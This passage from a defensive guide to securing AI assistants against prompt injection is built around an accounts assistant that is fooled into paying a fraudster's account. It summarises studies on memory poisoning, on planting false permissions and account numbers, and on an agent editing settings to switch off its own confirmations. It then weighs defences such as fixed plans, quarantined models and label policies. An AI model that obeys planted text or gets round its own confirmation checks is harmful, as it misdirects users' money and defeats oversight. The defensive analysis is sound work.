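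Both studies suggest that genuine notes can crowd out false ones, but neither shows that a firm can rely on this. Maria's assistant may have dozens of correct notes about Harlow Paper but none about a supplier that joined last week. The attack also works only if the attacker can write to the memory by asking questions. If the firm later lets suppliers query the assistant, it should keep their sessions out of the notes that staff use.

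### Memories planted through documents

A false memory is more likely to reach the accounts assistant through a document or an email. Pulipaka and colleagues call this sleeper memory poisoning, because the planted memory does nothing until a later conversation makes it relevant. They planted reusable text in news articles, legal filings, code and other documents to make assistants store false memories about the user, then measured storage, retrieval and use separately. The table shows the results for memories meant to affect an agent's actions. The last two columns cover later requests on a related subject.

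| Model | Stored by the model itself | Stored by a separate manager | Returned later | Acted on once returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 61.5% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 46.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 82.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 65.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 59.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 94% | 60% |

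The models differed most in how often they stored planted memories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored them, but it acted on 60% of them once they were in its prompt. Storage also depended on the software around the model. GPT-5.5 stored fewer planted memories when it used the document format and memory tool of another provider's assistant.

When the later request was unrelated, the memory returned in only 13% to 18% of cases, and the agents acted on it in 6% to 17% of the cases where it did. When the request was related, the whole sequence succeeded in 3.0% to 66.0% of cases, depending on the model. Memories that only changed preferences or beliefs succeeded more often, at 41.0% to 73.9%. A payment instruction or a supplier's account number is the kind of memory that returns on a related request, because Maria will mention the supplier when she asks for the payment.

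The researchers also tried some of the attacks on the public web versions of the assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the planted memory in 24 of 25 cases. This shows that the attacks carry over to real products, but it is not a general success rate, because the researchers tested only attacks that had already worked in the laboratory.

Rules in the system prompt protected some models but not others. An automatically refined rule cut the storage of false preferences to 6.2% on Kimi K2.6, but storage rose to 64.6% under an adaptive attack, in which the researchers rewrote the planted text knowing the defended prompt. Delimiters combined with a simpler rule held storage at about 3% on the same model, but DeepSeek V4-Pro still stored more than half of the false preferences.

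In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested a case closer to the false account number. Their agents monitored a mailbox and calendar and turned incoming messages into memories without being asked. In one example, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed, and the agent later sends that colleague's mail to the attacker. Across five memory systems and four models, the agents stored the planted content about 98% of the time, and it affected later behaviour about 60% of the time on average. The storage rate was high partly because the design saved nearly everything, which a firm can change.

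### Permissions that nobody planted

A memory writer can also store permissions that nobody granted, even when no one is trying to deceive it. Cerruti and colleagues gave seven models long histories from procurement, cybersecurity and finance, with permissions that changed over time. In one case, an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer, then limits the permission to lunches. A purchasing record later lists the caterer under lunches and refreshments. The writer adds refreshments to the stored permission, and the agent places an order that nobody has authorised.

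The rate of unauthorised actions depended heavily on how the notes were updated. It was 0.8% when writers produced structured notes from the full history, and 27.7% when they saw only the previous notes and the newest part of the history. Once the notes contained a false permission, agents acted on it in 99.0% of trials. When the notes were corrected and nothing else changed, agents took the unauthorised action in 1 of 390 trials.

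That 99.0% is much higher than the 50.3% in AuthMem-Bench, but the agent's tasks were different. Cerruti and colleagues gave the agent an exact request and a record that explicitly permitted that request. In AuthMem-Bench, the agent had to find the missing value in a note, and it completed only about half of the tasks even when they were authorised.

The agent's own records can cause the same mistake. When the researchers fed log lines about the agent's decisions back to the writer, it created 171 permissions based only on those lines, compared with 4 when the added lines were neutral. So at Maria's firm, a record that the assistant drafted a payment to an account must not become a note that the firm approves payments to that account.

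### Attempts seen in ordinary email

Outside the laboratory, Microsoft (2026) examined 60 days of links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts meant to influence an assistant's memory. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. Typically, the link sat behind a button that offered to summarise a page. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt that asked for the summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Website owners could get ready-made tools for adding such buttons.

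The report is good evidence that ordinary businesses try to plant memories, since every case involved a real company promoting itself. It is much weaker evidence that these attempts work, because Microsoft gave no figures for how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the memory or how many later recommendations changed. Microsoft said that results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier cases in its own Copilot. The count also covers distinct prompts rather than messages sent, and it excludes links outside the email traffic Microsoft examined.

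Text from such a link reaches the assistant as if the user had written it, so a labelling system like the one in AuthMem-Bench would mark a note based on it as authorised. The software that opens the link has to record that the text came from a link, and the assistant should store nothing from it unless the user confirms.

### Rules for writing a note

The safest rule is to write no notes automatically once outside text has entered a session. Maria's assistant reads invoices in almost every session, so this rule would leave it with hardly any notes. A more useful version gives the note writer only the messages that Maria typed. It can then record that she wants amounts in sterling, but it never receives the stranger's email or the assistant's summary of it. The argument for this version is based on how the attacks work, and the firm should still test how many useful notes it loses.

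If the firm also wants notes from documents, Maria can confirm them. The code should show her the exact text it will store and the original sender, because a model's description of the note could mislead her. Her confirmation should cover only what she can judge. She can confirm that the firm prefers to pay on Fridays, but approving a note about a bank account doesn't verify the account. If the software then relabels the note as hers, one careless click is enough for a stranger's claim to be treated as Maria's own.

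Code should create a record of every note's source from the message log. Suppose Maria mentions Harlow Paper and the email supplies the account number. A note that combines them has two sources, and the number must keep the email's lower authority. In AuthMem-Bench, too, a user's remark on the same subject doesn't authorise a value that came from elsewhere. The software should also label each note separately, because giving every note the lowest authority found anywhere in the session blocked authorised and unauthorised actions equally in the tests.

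```
write(note, cited_messages):
    if a name, number or address in the note
       is missing from the cited messages:
        reject the note

    source = least trusted writer among the cited messages
    expiry = date set by the type of note

    if the note gives bank details:
        do not store it; compare it with the supplier register
    else if source is the user's own typing:
        store it among the user's notes
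    else:
        store it among outside claims, with the sender's name

    log the note, the cited messages and the model that wrote it
```

The check on names and numbers stops the model from attributing to Maria a value she never typed. It can't show whether she meant the statement as a rule or just mentioned it.

Strict source rules can also remove valid permissions. Cerruti and colleagues tested a filter that kept a permission only if every source it cited could grant one. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but completed legitimate actions fell from 93.1% to 53.2%, partly because the filter deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague who couldn't grant them. An instruction to store only permissions from an authorised approver worked better in procurement, where it cut unauthorised actions from 26.6% to 8.5% without reducing legitimate work. In cybersecurity, the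 same instruction raised unauthorised actions from 10.5% to 20.4% because the model produced more malformed updates. The software rejected those updates and kept the old notes, including permissions since withdrawn. When an update fails, it is safer to suspend the affected permission until someone has reviewed it.

### When a model scores the notes

Some systems use a model to judge whether a note is safe to store. Sunil and colleagues tried this with two models. GPT-4o-mini gave all 23 candidate notes low scores, so the assistant stored nothing. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave 82 notes a perfect score, and 54 of them were poisoned.

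AM-Sentry, the defence that Torres and colleagues propose, combines a model's scores by formula. Its middle setting rates each note from 0 to 1 on four points and calculates

usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The system stores a note if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. An untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2. The type score is 1.0 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. An instruction in an untrusted email therefore has a vulnerability of 1.0 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, and the system rejects it. If the model treats a false account number in the email as contact information, its vulnerability is only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. With the maximum score for utility and zero for trust, its usefulness is 0.6, so the system stores it.

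The strictest setting also checks whether the content could change the agent's behaviour and rejects the note if it could. It checks for contradictions with other memories too, but that check counts for only a tenth of the final score. Torres and colleagues report that AM-Sentry greatly reduced successful attacks with little loss of usefulness in the agents. But the weights suit a general assistant better than one that prepares payments, for which a single contradiction about an account number should be enough to reject the note.

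Ordinary code can do that comparison. If an email gives an account number that differs from the one in the firm's register, the code should leave the register unchanged and tell Maria. Many genuine changes of bank will also trigger the alert, and someone then has to phone the supplier on a number the firm already had. The check can't help with a new supplier, because the register has no account number to compare.

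### Rules for reading, expiry and rollback

With separate stores, code can select which notes a request may draw on before the model reads any of them. When Maria asks for a payment, the assistant could read her own preferences and nothing from the store of outside claims. If she asks what suppliers have written recently, it could search that store and show the sender of each claim. Retrieved notes should appear in their own labelled record, as in the well-assembled prompt earlier, and never under the system label. AM-Sentry also screens memories at this point and drops those that contain directives from untrusted sources or contradict trusted information. Such a screen can catch a note that passed the check when it was written but, like that check, it relies on a model's judgment.

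Expiry limits how long a mistake lasts. A permission to pay a supplier without asking might lapse after a month, and a preference for a report format after a year. Restrictions should stay until the user lifts them. If Maria's instruction to hold Harlow Paper's payment expired, the assistant would be free to pay while the dispute was still open. Expiry does little against an attacker who plants a memory immediately before the victim's session, which Dong and colleagues point out is possible.

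For an audit, the log should record which messages led to each note, who confirmed it, which later sessions loaded it, and what the assistant did in those sessions. When the firm discovers the stranger's email, code can find every note that cites it, every note written from those notes, and every payment draft that used any of them.

Rollback means restoring the notes to an earlier state or rebuilding them from the history. If the history still contains the malicious email, the writer may store the same claim again, so the firm has to exclude the email first. Cerruti and colleagues found that rebuilding the notes at regular intervals cut unauthorised actions from 27.7% to 4.3% on average without reducing legitimate work, though it used 1.2 to 3 times as many input tokens. The rate depended on timing in one small procurement test, where it was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the misleading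 records and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

### The false account number, from note to payment

The table shows how two versions of Maria's assistant handle the stranger's email. The version with labels also uses the rules above and looks up account numbers for payments in the supplier register.

| Event | Without source labels | With source labels and rules |
|---|---|---|
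| 3 September: Maria asks for a summary of the mailbox | The summary mentions Harlow Paper's new account | The summary mentions it and names the unverified sender |
| The session closes | The note writer stores the new number as a fact about the supplier | Code traces the number to the email, doesn't store it and tells Maria that it differs from the register |
| 1 October: Maria asks to pay the September invoice | The note returns under the system label, and the assistant prefers it to the number on the invoice | The assistant reads Maria's own notes, and code looks up the account in the register |
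| The draft | The money would go to the stranger | The money would go to Harlow Paper |
| The firm discovers the fraud | Staff delete the email, but the note remains and affects the next payment | The log shows who saw the claim, and there is no note to remove |

If Maria had pasted the email into her own message, the assistant would depend on the comparison with the register, which works only if nobody has updated the register from the same email.

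## Limiting what injected text can bring about

Ordinary code compares the account number with the register, so the check works even if the stranger's email completely fools the model. A builder can design the rest of the system the same way, by assuming that planted text will sometimes fool the model and limiting what the model can do when that happens.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger an action that could harm the system or its surroundings. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so each of their designs leaves the agent unable to do some tasks. The strictest design lets a model choose from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. An assistant that has to read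 invoices can't use this design, but several of the looser ones suit RAG.

### Fixing the plan before reading

Suppose Maria asks the assistant to pay Harlow Paper's September invoice. Before the retriever runs, the model writes a plan to find the invoice, read the amount, and draft one payment to Harlow Paper. The software then accepts only the calls in that plan. If a retrieved email contains an instruction to forward the mailbox, the instruction has no effect because the plan has no step that sends email.

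Planted text can still change the values that go into the planned steps. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to email the day's schedule to his boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can rewrite the whole message. Limiting an agent to a few harmless-looking tools can also leave room for an attack. An agent that has committed only to finding and moving files could still move private ones to a public network drive. The plan should fix as many details as the request allows. For payments, these include the payee and the number of payments.

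Like the request-derived authorizers described earlier, this design depends on the software finding the user's real request, and it does not protect against text that Maria pastes into her message.

### Handling each document in its own call

Maria might instead ask which of 200 files in the shared folder are unpaid invoices. If one prompt contains many files, a malicious file can change how the model treats the others. The map-reduce design gives each file its own model call, which has no tools and must answer in a fixed format. A separate step then combines the answers.

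Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this to an agent that collects the month's invoices and emails them to an accounts department. Each call returns only whether its file is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file included, but could have done the same by sending something that looked like an invoice. The combining step can be ordinary code, or a model with tools if code first checks each answer, for example to confirm that it is a number.

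The combining rule determines how much influence one file has. If the code counts unpaid invoices, each file can change the count by at most one. If it adds up the amounts, a single false total of £900,000 can outweigh all the others. Separate calls can't detect that two invoices charge for the same delivery, so code has to compare the invoice and order numbers that the calls return.

### One model that reads and another that acts

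Willison proposed the dual-model design in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees retrieved text. A quarantined model reads retrieved text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the orchestrator, passes data between them. Maria's payment would go as follows:

1. The privileged model asks for the invoice. The orchestrator stores it and returns only a name, $INVOICE.
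2. The privileged model asks the quarantined one for the total in $INVOICE. The orchestrator stores the reply as $AMOUNT.
3. The privileged model requests a payment of $AMOUNT to Harlow Paper. The orchestrator inserts the actual figure when it runs the tool.

Injected text can manipulate the quarantined model as easily as any other, so the design's safety depends on what that model can return. Free text is the hardest output to make safe. Suppose Maria wants a reply to a supplier's email, and the quarantined model drafts it from that email and her recent correspondence. Planted text could make the model hide private data in the draft using non-printing characters, or add an injection aimed at the recipient's assistant. The privileged model refers to the draft by name without seeing its contents, so it would detect neither. If the software instead shows the draft to the privileged model, the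 planted text reaches a model that has tools.

Accepting only a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list is safer because it keeps instructions out, but it doesn't limit the harm from a false value. An eight-digit account number carries less than 27 bits (log₂ 10⁸ ≈ 26.6), which is too little for a useful instruction but enough to send the money to any account with such a number. The software should therefore take the account number from the register, however tightly it restricts the quarantined model's reply.

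### Removing text that has served its purpose

Software can also delete text from the prompt once the model no longer needs it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query, then removes the customer's words before a model writes the reply.

The accounts assistant can do this with retrieved passages. After answering a question about Harlow Paper, the software could drop the four passages and keep only the amount and due date. If Maria then asks for an email to the landlord, the stranger's text is no longer there to influence it. A follow-up question about the invoice would need another search.

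Even after text is removed, anything a model wrote based on it can still carry the text's influence. For a medical chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe one version that removes the patient's message and a stricter one that also removes the model's summary of the symptoms.

### Labels that follow each value

The dual-model design keeps planted text away from the model that chooses actions, but it doesn't check whether a value is suitable for the action that uses it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds this check. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the system, CaMeL's privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. For Maria's request, the program might look like this:

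```
invoice = find_invoice("Harlow Paper", "September")
amount  = ask_quarantined("What is the total due?",
                          invoice, number)
account = look_up_register("Harlow Paper")
draft_payment("Harlow Paper", account, amount)
```

An interpreter runs the program and attaches two labels to every value, one for its sources and one for who may read it. Whenever the program calls a tool, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the labels and permits or refuses the call. The firm's policy could require every account number to come from the register. If the model's program had taken the account number from the invoice, the interpreter would have refused to run the last line.

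FIDES, a system from Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses one tool call at a time. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Its labels have an integrity part, which records whether outsiders could have influenced a value, and a confidentiality part, which records who may see it. When the system combines two values, it also combines their labels with an operation called a join, written ⊔. In the simplest version, integrity is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and

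T ⊔ T = T  T ⊔ U = U

One untrusted ingredient therefore makes the result untrusted. A more detailed label lists the possible writers *W* and the permitted readers *R*:

(*W*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*W*₂, *R*₂) = (*W*₁ ∪ *W*₂, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂)

When a system combines two inputs, anyone who could write either one may have influenced the result, and only people allowed to read both may read it.

A language model complicates this, because software can't easily trace which part of a prompt influenced which part of the output. FIDES therefore labels the output with the join of all the labels in the prompt. If the model reads one stranger's email, every part of its next tool call is untrusted, including a payee that Maria named herself.

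To avoid this, FIDES hides a tool result in a variable when showing it would make the conversation's label more restrictive. Other results stay visible, so the model receives more information than the privileged model in a strict dual-model design. If the model needs a hidden value, it can open the variable, which makes the conversation's label more restrictive, or query a quarantined model for an answer in a fixed format. The answer's label includes this format, so a policy can allow a yes or no drawn from an untrusted document but block free text from it.

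Before a tool runs, FIDES can apply two rules:

- A consequential call may run only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted.
- A call that sends data out may run only if everyone who can read the destination is a permitted reader of the data.

A developer can also write a separate rule for each argument. For a message, the rules might require a trusted recipient but allow the body to include text from the web.

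### The labels on one payment

Suppose Harlow Paper's invoice is for £1,840, and the finance office has recorded a £140 credit for the damaged delivery and written an internal note about the dispute.

| Value | Possible writers | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice number and total | {Harlow} | {finance, bank, Harlow} |
| Credit | {finance} | {finance, bank, Harlow} |
| Account number from the register | {finance} | {finance, bank, Harlow} |
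| Internal note | {finance} | {finance} |

The amount to pay is £1,840 − £140 = £1,700. Its label is

writers = {Harlow} ∪ {finance} = {Harlow, finance}

readers = {finance, bank, Harlow} ∩ {finance, bank, Harlow} = {finance, bank, Harlow}

In the simpler version, the integrity label is U ⊔ T = U, so subtracting a trusted number from an untrusted one gives an untrusted result. The rule for consequential calls would block this payment and every other payment whose amount comes from an invoice.

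The firm therefore needs a rule for each argument. It could accept a payee or account number only if the finance office wrote it or Maria included it in her own request. For the amount, it could also accept a figure written by the named supplier, as long as it doesn't exceed the purchase order. The £1,700 passes. An account number from the stranger's email fails because the stranger is among its writers.

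Now suppose the model adds the internal note to the payment reference, after the invoice number. The permitted readers of the reference are then {finance, bank, Harlow} ∩ {finance} = {finance}. But the bank and Harlow Paper can also read a payment reference, so the confidentiality rule blocks the call.

These checks don't establish that the firm owes £1,840. Harlow Paper could bill for goods it never delivered, and every label would still be correct. The labels are also reliable only if the software that received the invoice identified its sender correctly.

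### Completion and security on AgentDojo

FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo when it had suitable policies, but every planner that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, let some attacks through without policy checks. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. With the checks off, FIDES's utility was 6.3% lower than the basic planner's. FIDES therefore seems to do better under the checks because they refuse fewer of its calls.

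Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL with newer models on AgentDojo's banking suite, which has 16 tasks and nine attacks. They compared it with Randori, an agent they built. Randori's label checks are always on, but its privileged model can endorse specific untrusted data, which marks that data as acceptable for a trusted use. The model makes these endorsements while writing the plan, before outside text can influence the model.

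| System | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacked runs in which the attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 231 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 357 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 430 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 432 of 432 |
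| Randori, no endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2% | 432 of 432 |

Turning on CaMeL's policies nearly halved the number of completed tasks and stopped the few attacks that had been getting through. Because there were few tasks, the completion rates are uncertain by about plus or minus 19 to 27 percentage points. The table also leaves out the many attacked CaMeL runs that never finished. Still, other results also show far fewer tasks completed with policies on. On AgentDojo's Slack suite, a system called TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 tasks without policies and 8 with them, and CaMeL completed 7 with policies.

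The near-perfect security scores are weaker evidence for the policies than they look. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the plan for the user's task would never include the action the attacker needed. Fixing the plan before reading retrieved text is generally enough to defeat those attacks, regardless of the labels. Buyers can better judge such scores if they ask how many of a benchmark's attacks could have succeeded through a call already in the plan.

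Five attacks succeeded against CaMeL with its policies off, and two of them got around the fixed plan. The user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so the file's text could determine which tool ran. Randori's two failures came from a similar task, in which the user asked it to make whatever payment a file specified and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, Randori blocked the attack but completed fewer legitimate tasks.

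Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's original evaluation also recorded two successful injections. One was this kind of payment, which CaMeL's developers consider outside the threat it is meant to stop. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews, and the benchmark counted this as a successful attack.

### Choices that have to depend on a document

Requests that leave a decision to a document are common in an accounts office. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill. The agent learns the amount and the account only when it reads the bill. If a note planted in the bill adds a service charge payable to someone else, a list of permitted tools won't block that payment, because the user's request also needs the payment tool. Treating all retrieved text as mere data would rule out some legitimate requests. If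 Maria asks the assistant to do what a colleague requested by email, it has to act on the email.

ARGUS records which texts and earlier actions led to each new action. It divides retrieved text into benign and anomalous parts. Before an action that changes anything, it checks whether the benign parts alone justify the action and whether the action stays within limits drawn from the user's request. Weng and colleagues tested it on 40 tasks, each with eight types of attack. It cut the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%. It completed 87.5% of the tasks when there was no attack and used 24% more tokens than the undefended agent.

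This is useful for tasks that a strict label policy would block, but it offers no guarantee. ARGUS has to use the text itself to classify which parts are benign, so the limit that Fei and colleagues proved also applies to it.

Maria's firm can reduce the problem by letting documents determine only which of the firm's pre-approved options the assistant takes. An invoice could determine which open order the assistant pays and how much, up to the order's value, but it could not add a supplier or an account. If asked to do whatever an email requests, the assistant would have to refuse when the email calls for something outside those options.

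### What can be proved

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, argue that an agent is secure only if it has four properties:

- Instruction integrity: every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user, or to a document the user told the agent to follow.
- Data flow integrity: values reach only the tools and destinations that their sources permit.
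- Judgment integrity: irrelevant planted text doesn't change the agent's decisions.
- Tool integrity: each tool does only what its description covers.

They rate CaMeL as fully enforcing the properties for instructions and data flow, and as doing nothing for judgment or tools. Judgment is a particular problem for RAG, because a system that only answers questions takes no action for a policy to refuse. Qu and colleagues define judgment integrity as

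*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

Here *q* is the user's request, *d* the documents and *J* the agent's decision. δ is planted text that wouldn't change a correct reasoner's answer, such as praise that a paper's author inserts to influence a reviewing agent. Even a system with this property could give Maria a false account number. The number is relevant to her question, and a perfect reasoner that had only the email would repeat it.

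The rating also overstates what CaMeL has been shown to enforce. Garby and colleagues found several gaps in its label tracking. In one, inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text made the value trusted, which is the kind of laundering CaMeL is meant to prevent. The labels can also miss information revealed by a condition. Suppose a program sets a variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" if an account balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so the variable keeps its public label even though its value reveals something about the balance. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop outside the labelled part of the system. An attacker who can observe whether a policy blocked each attempt could learn a secret one bit at a time.

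The proof for FIDES covers only direct copying of secret data, so an observer could still learn something from which tools the agent calls. Garby and colleagues wrote a small programming language for agents and used a proof checker to verify that no program written in it leaks secrets into public outputs, apart from what an observer can learn when a run fails to finish. This guarantee depends on the tools labelling their data correctly.

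In *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, Dongol (2026) asks what an attacker can do with planted instructions but not with planted data. He compares the real agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent has *relative integrity* if, for every sequence of effects the attacker can cause, some other document could lead the reference agent to produce the same sequence.

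In his example, a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If planted text adds a payment to Mallory, the agent lacks relative integrity, because no invoice would make the reference agent pay twice. If the text only redirects the payment to Mallory, relative integrity still holds, because an invoice naming her as payee would have the same result. A system proven secure against injected instructions can therefore still pay a fraudster who supplies a false account number.

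Dongol also proved results about common defences, which hold for simplified models of the systems:

- If the system disables every tool that planted text could call, and does so by the first untrusted read, the attacker gains nothing from instructions. In AgentDojo's banking task, this also blocks the payment the user wanted.
- A list of approved payees interferes less and stops payments to anyone else, but planted text can still make the agent pay an approved supplier twice. Maria's firm could add a limit of one draft per invoice number.
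- A quarantined model can leak private notes through a reply that the plan would have sent anyway. Labels that stop such a reply from leaving the system prevent the leak.

He applies the same method to programs that run partly inside an enclave, a protected area of a computer that the surrounding system can't read or alter. In one example, protected code looks up a key's position in an untrusted index. It can use the result safely if it first checks that position in its own table. In all the split programs he proves safe, the protected code either checks values from outside against data the surrounding system can't change or doesn't use them. A retrieval system can check an account number on an invoice the same way, using the supplier register as the protected table.

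### Links, images and other outputs

Displaying an answer can itself be an action, as in EchoLeak, where loading an image leaked private data. Dongol notes that a list of approved domains did not stop the leak because an approved Microsoft Teams address forwarded the request to the attacker. After the patch, Copilot reportedly began removing embedded images and some links from incoming external content.

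A builder can also limit how data leaves through the assistant's output. The accounts assistant can display its answers as plain text, with no images. When Maria needs a link to an invoice, the model can return the document's ID and code can create the link, so the model never writes an address. A link written by the model is less dangerous than an image because Maria has to click it, but its address can still carry data. The software should also turn off link previews, which may fetch the address before she clicks.

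Email drafts, payment references and web searches can also carry data out. The confidentiality rule should apply to all of them, and code should strip out their non-printing characters. Even a tool that can fetch only one fixed address, with no data attached, lets planted text trigger an action the user never requested.

### Access rights and least privilege

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that an agent have no more access than the person using it, and less where possible. In a RAG system, code should apply the user's file permissions before the search. If the retriever can read everything and the model has to withhold what the user shouldn't see, one successful injection can expose the whole index.

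An assistant with the same permissions as Maria can still read private files and prepare payments. The firm can narrow this access by task. A session that answers questions from the mailbox doesn't need the payment tool, and a session that prepares payments can be limited to reading invoices that staff have matched to orders. The payment tool's credentials should let it draft a payment but not send the money.

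Permissions also matter when the assistant delivers an answer. Suppose one source document is open to Maria, Tom and Ana, and another to Tom, Ana and Lee. Only Tom and Ana may read an answer that draws on both. If Tom asked the question in a channel that all four can read, the software should send him the answer privately. The software should also reuse a stored answer only for people who may read all of its sources.

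The assistant must not be able to change its own limits. Dongol describes a 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot's agent mode, which asked the user to confirm commands but could edit a settings file without asking. One setting in that file turned off the confirmations, so planted text could make the agent change the setting and then run a command without confirmation. Microsoft's code editor now asks before the agent edits such files. At Maria's firm, the assistant should not be able to change the policies, the access rights or the supplier register.

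### When to ask for approval

Asking Maria to approve an action can cover cases that no fixed policy handles well, but her approval has to apply to the exact call. In Dongol's model, approving only the use of a tool fails because planted text can trigger its own call and use up the approval. Approving the exact call works if the language model eventually stops following planted text.

Code should therefore fill in the approval screen from the call itself. Maria would see the payee, the amount, the account number and the source of each. Once she approves, the software must run the call with those values and ask again if any of them change.

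People also get tired of being asked to approve actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded users approve unsafe actions and stop reading notices that annoy them. Checking an email is fairly easy on a desktop screen but much harder through a voice interface, and even a careful reader can miss data hidden in non-printing characters. Their paper cites general research on fatigue and reliance on algorithms but doesn't measure how often users of AI agents approve an attack.

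The firm should ask Maria to approve only decisions that she can judge and that don't come up often. If it makes 400 payments a month and 12 are above the order value, asking about those 12 gives her a better chance of noticing a problem than asking about all 400. An attacker could still send enough suspicious invoices to make the approval requests routine, so the software should limit how many requests one sender can trigger.

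### Matching the design to the action

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise combining designs because no single design is likely to cover every threat. The table below shows which actions each design suits in a system like the accounts assistant.

| Design | Actions it suits | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-text answers, with no tools | Answering questions from documents | Put false facts in the answer |
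| Plan fixed before reading | A known series of calls, such as finding an invoice and drafting one payment | Change any value the plan takes from a document |
| One call for each document | Sorting, counting or extracting values from many files | Change the result for its own file |
| Quarantined model with fixed answer formats | Calls that need a number, a date or a choice from a list | Supply a false value in the right format |
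| Quarantined model with free text | Drafts and summaries that a person will read | Write any part of the text and include private data the model was given |
| Removing text after use | Later, unrelated requests in the same session | Act through anything a model wrote from it |
| Labels with a policy for each tool | Payments and messages to outsiders | Supply values the policy accepts from that writer |
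| Approved payees, with a register lookup | Payments to existing suppliers | Change the amount, within the limits set by code |
| Approval of the exact call | Rare actions, such as payments above the order value | Succeed if the user misses the problem |
| No access for the assistant | Changes to the register, access rights or policies | Mislead a member of staff into making the change |

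## Testing whether the separation holds

One mislabelled note or one tool without a policy can undo these limits, so the firm should test its assistant with simulated attacks before release and after every change to its models, prompts or data sources. These tests should run the whole pipeline, from the mailbox to the payment tool, on a copy of the system that can't move real money or email real people.

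### A test procedure

The firm first writes down the outcomes it forbids, in terms specific enough to check. For Maria's assistant, these could be:

- a draft payment that Maria didn't request, or a second draft for the same invoice
- a draft with an account number that came from neither the supplier register nor Maria, or with an amount or date that differs from the genuine invoice
- private text in a message, link or payment reference that an outsider can read
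- a stored note that credits Maria with something an outsider wrote
- an answer that repeats an account number from an unverified email without naming the source

The tester then plants harmless markers at every entry in the inventory, including file names, tool descriptions and quoted replies. A marker might be an instruction to draft a one-penny payment to a test account, or a false account number with no instruction. If each entry has its own account number, the number in any resulting draft identifies the entry that caused it.

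Test results for one entry point don't reliably predict results for another. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models by putting identical text in either a tool's output or its description. In 35 of the 78 pairs of models, the model that looked safer in one place looked less safe in the other. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through outputs and 74.6% through descriptions, while the rates for GPT-4.1 were 54.9% and 6.8%. Testing only outputs understated the risk by a median of just 1.4 percentage points, but nobody could have known in advance which models were the exceptions.

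Each case needs three runs. In the first, Maria makes an ordinary request and the planted text is present. The second repeats the request without the planted text, to see whether the assistant makes the same mistake anyway. In the third, Maria asks for the marker task herself, to confirm that the assistant will do it. AgentDojo includes a similar check, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

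The tester should add the planted text to a document without replacing any of the original text. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an AgentDojo case in which the injection overwrote the bill that the user wanted to pay, so the agent couldn't complete the task however well it resisted the attack.

The log should record whether the marker is present, and under which role label, at every stage: the index, the retriever's results, the reranker's selection, every rewritten query or summary, the answering model's prompt, the notes, the proposed tool call and the authorizer's decision. If no payment appears, the log shows whether the retriever never selected the email, the model did not act on it or the authorizer blocked the call. Summaries reword text, so it is better to search the log for the account number than for a whole sentence, and to read a sample by hand.

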